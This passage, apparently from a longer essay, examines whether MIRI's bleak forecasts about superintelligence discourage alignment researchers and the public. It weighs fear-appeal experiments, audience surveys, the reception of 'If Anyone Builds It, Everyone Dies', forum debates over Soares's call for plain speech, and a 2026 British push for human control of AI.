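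The gifts do show that Yudkowsky's pessimism did not make MIRI impossible to fund. But by then he and Soares had published a bestselling book calling for a halt to the race to build superintelligence, and MIRI was raising money to help bring about that halt. Donors may respond better to a grim forecast when it comes with a plan they can fund.

### Experiments on frightening messages

An experiment can separate the effect of a message from everything else that happened in 2022. The most relevant experiments tested other messages, and nearly all recruited from the general public.

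Fear appeals are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a less frightening message or none. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

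This counts against the claim that frightening people without offering a remedy makes them give up, since those messages still had a positive effect. It also supports the advice to tell newcomers how they can help, since messages that included a remedy had roughly twice the effect. But leaving out a remedy is different from predicting that every remedy will fail, as "Death With Dignity" did. Many of the studies also concerned health, where a person who stops smoking or gets screened has a good chance of benefiting personally, while one more alignment researcher can't expect their work to save even their own life.

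Climate change is a closer comparison, because no individual can solve it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented gloomy information about the consequences of climate change to provoke negative emotions. It raised willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. Participants could also do a tedious number-checking task to have real trees planted. None of the interventions increased how much of the task people did, and the gloomy one reduced it.

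That difference matters for the objection because a career in alignment takes much more effort than a social media post. If the pattern carries over, an announcement of doom could get a lot of attention but produce few new researchers. A few minutes of dull work for a climate charity is a poor proxy for a career choice, though, and someone who refuses that work might still choose a career in alignment.

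Experiments on AI risk have mostly measured concern. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms such as bias and disinformation, but not whether it makes people give up.

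Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer to measuring motivation. They wanted to find out which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them in sets of four to 1,063 Americans, who picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last overall. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes.

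A ranking of this kind shows which messages are stronger than others, but even the weakest could still motivate people more than no message would. All the participants saw a mixture of themes, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything. The ranking also compared extinction with other dangers, whereas Yudkowsky's critics wanted to know whether a hopeless account of extinction does worse than a hopeful one.

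*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who was by then MIRI's president. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimated chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This audience, as a whole, therefore did not lose interest in prevention as it grew more pessimistic.

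The study had no control group, and people can agree that something should be a priority without doing anything about it. Respondents may also have wanted to please a speaker who had just argued for the answers they gave. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, so the results would miss anyone who left in despair, as would the comments on the essay.

### From the public to prospective researchers

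Gloom could do less or more harm among people who might join the field than among the public. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledged that early warnings of mortal danger had moved the existing AI safety community to act, and suggested that its members are unusually able to face such messages and stay effective. That is a reason not to apply their ranking to recruitment. But the existing community is a biased sample, since people whom the warnings paralysed never joined it.

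Technical skill might help too, because a capable programmer can imagine contributing to alignment in a way that most people who sign petitions cannot. But the same programmer also has other attractive careers and can better understand an argument that all current research will fail.

The study with the most relevant participants is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which gave AI experts articles about safety to read. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to establish that the articles had caused it. Most AI researchers are far from despair. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey of over 4,000 researchers which suggests that existential risk is not their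 main worry. People who think the danger is small have no reason to be demoralised by it, so disbelief is more likely than despair to keep them out of alignment research.

The objection therefore concerns a much smaller group, who already accept that AI could kill everyone and are deciding whether to spend years trying to prevent it. A training programme with 2,000 applicants could test the objection on them. It could send everyone who enquires the same bleak forecast, also give a random half practical advice on how to help, and compare how many in each half apply and how many are still working in the field a few years later.

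## Does the objection apply to MIRI's later public campaign?

In "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky expected that a few people would understand the danger but that "nobody's going to listen to those people, in the end". He also doubted that listening would be enough, since a less careful company would go ahead anyway. Within a year he was asking governments to stop every company at once. MIRI then made that request its main purpose, so it now asks for something Yudkowsky did not ask for in the 2022 essay.

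### From dignity to a shutdown

On 29 March 2023, *TIME* published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause, which he considered far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs (the long computations that produce the most powerful AI systems), with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every specialised chip sold. They would have to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

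Yudkowsky's forecast was as grim as before. He wrote that everyone would die if humanity went ahead. But he also reported "a tiny flash of hope", because friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the danger, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build such a thing. He thought this reaction was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years.

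Some readers of the article worried, as critics had in 2022, about its effect on others. One expected it to alienate people and make the field less credible to those who took alignment seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another reader tested this by sending the article to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted the experts enough to favour slowing down drastically. Another favoured safeguards and found the article overwrought. A third reader reported breaking down in tears and then repeated Yudkowsky's demand to shut everything down, so distress did not make that person give up on prevention. These are a handful of self-selected people and their friends, but their reactions are more encouraging than one would expect if the objection were right.

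In early 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why it would now put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had been more receptive than it expected. Yudkowsky's article had been *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had opened by asking the participants for their P(doom). Bourgon still considered policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work.

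One person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities in a note Bourgon published with his explanation. This person thought research was still what MIRI did best, and that regulators and company leaders needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones.

In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy whose stated aim was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the international controls and procedures they would need if they later decided to stop. MIRI also suggested that sympathetic readers help by talking to friends and family about the danger, sharing its material and reporting how people responded, voting with AI in mind, applying for a job or donating. Readers of "Death With Dignity" in 2022 could find this kind of advice only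 in the comments.

In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe reports that MIRI's staff agreed on the need for a global halt but disagreed about whom to address and what would persuade them. By spring 2024 the communications manager, Gretta Duleba, had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. Veterans knew the mistakes technical readers made, newer writers knew how to teach a general audience, and each group doubted the other's approach. Howe also describes many false starts in trying to make MIRI's bluntness approachable.

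### What a conditional warning changes

Yudkowsky and Soares put the new message in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional warning, which leaves open that people might not build it. *The title is reasonable*, a forum essay defending the book, explains that "it" means an AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that every useful AI would be fatal, and they express some hope for narrow systems that work on biomedical problems.

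Unlike an unconditional forecast of doom, a conditional warning gives people more reason to act as it gets bleaker. Suppose governments halt development with probability *q*. Let *h* be the chance of survival if they do and *b* the chance if they do not. The overall chance of survival is then

*qh* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Raising *q* by one percentage point adds one hundredth of *h* − *b*. If *h* is 80% and *b* is 50%, the gain is 0.3 percentage points. If *b* is only 2%, the gain is 0.78 points. A voter who accepts the grimmer forecast therefore has more than twice as much reason to support a halt, provided the vote raises the chance of a halt by the same amount in both cases.

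The same bleak forecast can motivate a campaigner and discourage an alignment researcher, because the researcher is trying to raise *b*. As with the original essay, a bleaker forecast makes the same research count for less. The research also matters less if a halt makes it unnecessary.

MIRI's leaders gave technical researchers another reason to be discouraged. Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. MIRI continued to fund some alignment research, and a halt would give such research more time. But a student who took Yudkowsky and Soares's view seriously might reasonably choose politics or neuroscience over an alignment team.

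One reader of Bourgon's explanation predicted that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but would "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". This is a new form of the self-fulfilling-prophecy objection. If the warning drives capable people out of alignment and a company builds superintelligence anyway, the company will be less likely to control it, and the prediction in the book's title will be more likely to come true. No one has measured whether MIRI's campaign has had this effect. The damage would be smaller if the people who left worked effectively for a halt, since they would be raising *q* instead of *b*.

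A conditional warning has one advantage over the prophecies Merton described, because it can prevent a disaster without turning out false. If governments read the book and ban superintelligence, its title can still be true. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore want their campaign to succeed without having to hope that they are wrong about the danger.

### Soares's case for speaking without shame

In June 2025, three months before the book came out, Soares published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that people who worry about AI should say what they believe, loudly and often, even if they work in policy. In his view, listeners tend to dismiss a concern if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious threat. By courage he meant naming the main problem plainly, which he said a person can do politely.

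Soares told a story about a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting in perhaps three years.

His main evidence was the response to requests for endorsements of the book, and it varied a great deal from group to group.

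| People approached | Response |
|---|---|
| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, one had no time |
| People with a slight personal connection to the authors, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Almost all reacted favourably, and most endorsed the book |
| Famous people contacted without an introduction | Few replied |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
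| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book privately |

When Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would endorse it in public. The result for national security professionals is the most informative, because he gave both the number he approached and the number who agreed. But seven people is a very small sample, and he did not say how he chose them.

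The moderator who recommended the essay to the forum's readers found its argument only moderately convincing because it relied heavily on endorsements. The moderator suspected that MIRI had worked hard to get impressive ones, so they might not represent how people usually respond. The moderator wanted experiments on which kinds of language work with which audiences. Someone involved with the book replied that the endorsements would have been surprising even if MIRI had picked only the best.

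Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their beliefs. But he thought it was usually a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener does not find it so. Listeners may then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and may not feel free to say they disagree. He recommended stating concerns plainly while making clear which parts are contentious. In his own conversations, he tries to signal that it is easier to accept that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take what belongs to humans.

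Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He meant people who are unsure whether the risk is 25% or 90%, and who express only that uncertainty when an official asks how bad things look. They are often quite sure that the race to build superintelligence is reckless, and he wanted them to say that first. Another commenter, whose own estimate was closer to 25%, said this would not be honest for them. They thought a badly designed attempt to stop AI could make matters worse, so they could not call for a stop without saying what kind they wanted.

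Shlegeris also objected that the dinner story was evidence about which beliefs an official would welcome, not about how a person should voice them. He was right, and the endorsements have the same problem. Nobody presented the same argument timidly to one group and confidently to another, so Soares's evidence cannot separate the effect of courage from the effect of the argument.

The two also disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill that, by Soares's account, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill thought a milder version might have become law. Soares thought the bill had confused people by proposing paperwork as the answer to a threat of extinction. Shlegeris expected that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. Soares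 recalled that he had thought so too when he gave his advice, but had expected a blunter bill to improve the public debate. He admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory. The friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what was politically acceptable, but was still not sure the bill should have been bolder.

A reader with a background in biomedicine raised a concern closer to the original objection. This reader wrote that ordinary people who see a post about the risks of AI will become disillusioned because they can't influence anything, and that years of protests with little result had taught them to expect failure. A volunteer with PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, answered that despite being very bad at organising, they had started a local chapter and had some effect on their representative's office. The first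 reader replied that warnings and protests had become tiring, and that campaigners needed to publicise their victories at least as much as the danger.

The reader also suggested starting with familiar problems such as jobs and deepfakes. Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI had once held a similar view but had abandoned it. PauseAI had persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, but got no response. This person now wanted the threat of extinction at the centre of everything PauseAI did. The failure counts against one indirect approach but does not show that talk of extinction would have recruited the artists. When Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans to compare messages, those about jobs and children did best.

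### How people received the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached a much larger audience than a forum post could. It appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list of 5 October, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* both named it among the best books of the year. Before publication, a supporter estimated that about 5,000 copies had been preordered and that another 20,000 would take it to the top of the bestseller list. According to *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's allies encouraged preorders because they hoped a place on the list would bring the book to policymakers' attention.

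Some of the praise came from outside the alignment field. The computer security expert Bruce Schneier called the book "sober but highly readable". Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, said that the issue demanded attention. Neither statement endorses a worldwide shutdown, so the praise is better evidence that people took the book's argument seriously than that they accepted it. The physicist Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade, but he had been warning about AI for years.

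Clara Collier was more critical in the magazine *Asterisk*. She found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, and said she could not guess whether newcomers would find it convincing. She was criticizing the argument's quality, and a weak argument could put off careful readers even if its pessimism did not.

Another safety nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, recommended the book and used interest in it to attract subscribers to its own newsletter. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one person said that it had given them the courage to talk about AI risk with people around them, and another offered to translate the book into Croatian for free.

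The same discussion showed how a campaign against building AI could lose allies inside AI companies. Some commenters argued that people who work at those companies were evil, and one compared them to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and had preordered the book, found the comparison abhorrent and said it did not make him want to deal with people who held such views. Soares had not made the comparison, and he discouraged argument about whether AI company employees were evil. But warning people about what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence encourages them to blame the builders, some of whom are also trying to make it safe.

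### The 2026 debate and the politicians

By 2026, critics of defeatism worried less that it would discourage alignment researchers and more that it would weaken public pressure for regulation. One forum essayist thought a commenter taught people to feel helpless by comparing humanity facing AI with Native Americans facing European settlers. Native Americans could not have changed the settlers' intentions, but humans are building AI and can still decide how to build it. If people feel powerless, the essayist argued, they will put less pressure on governments, and companies will face less oversight.

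The essayist offered no evidence that defeatist language has this effect. The argument applies to anyone who says superintelligence is coming whatever people do, but much less to MIRI, which is warning about a decision people are still making. It applies more to MIRI when MIRI tells supporters that its own policy efforts will very probably fail. Amodei's 2026 complaint that extreme demands had provoked a backlash is a separate objection, which a hopeful tone would not address.

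MIRI could not tell donors much about how effective its next projects would be. In its 2025 fundraiser, it said these projects would differ from anything it had tried before and that the book was the nearest thing to a precedent.

Politicians are listening more than Yudkowsky expected in 2022. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement titled "We need to draw a line in the sand", his office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham also warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

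A head of government who asks other countries to keep AI under control is taking part in the kind of political effort that the 2022 essay gave readers little reason to attempt. This does not quite refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which was about whether anyone would listen "in the end", when a company was about to build the fatal system. Burnham's proposals also fall well short of the shutdown MIRI wants.

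There is no public evidence that MIRI influenced Burnham, and people disagree about how much it has influenced politicians elsewhere. Shlegeris thought opinion in Washington had changed almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Another commenter, who had struggled to get the word "extinction" into a report on AI they helped write in 2023, gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Soares thought blunt advocates deserved much of the credit. He said congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that their reaction was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky.
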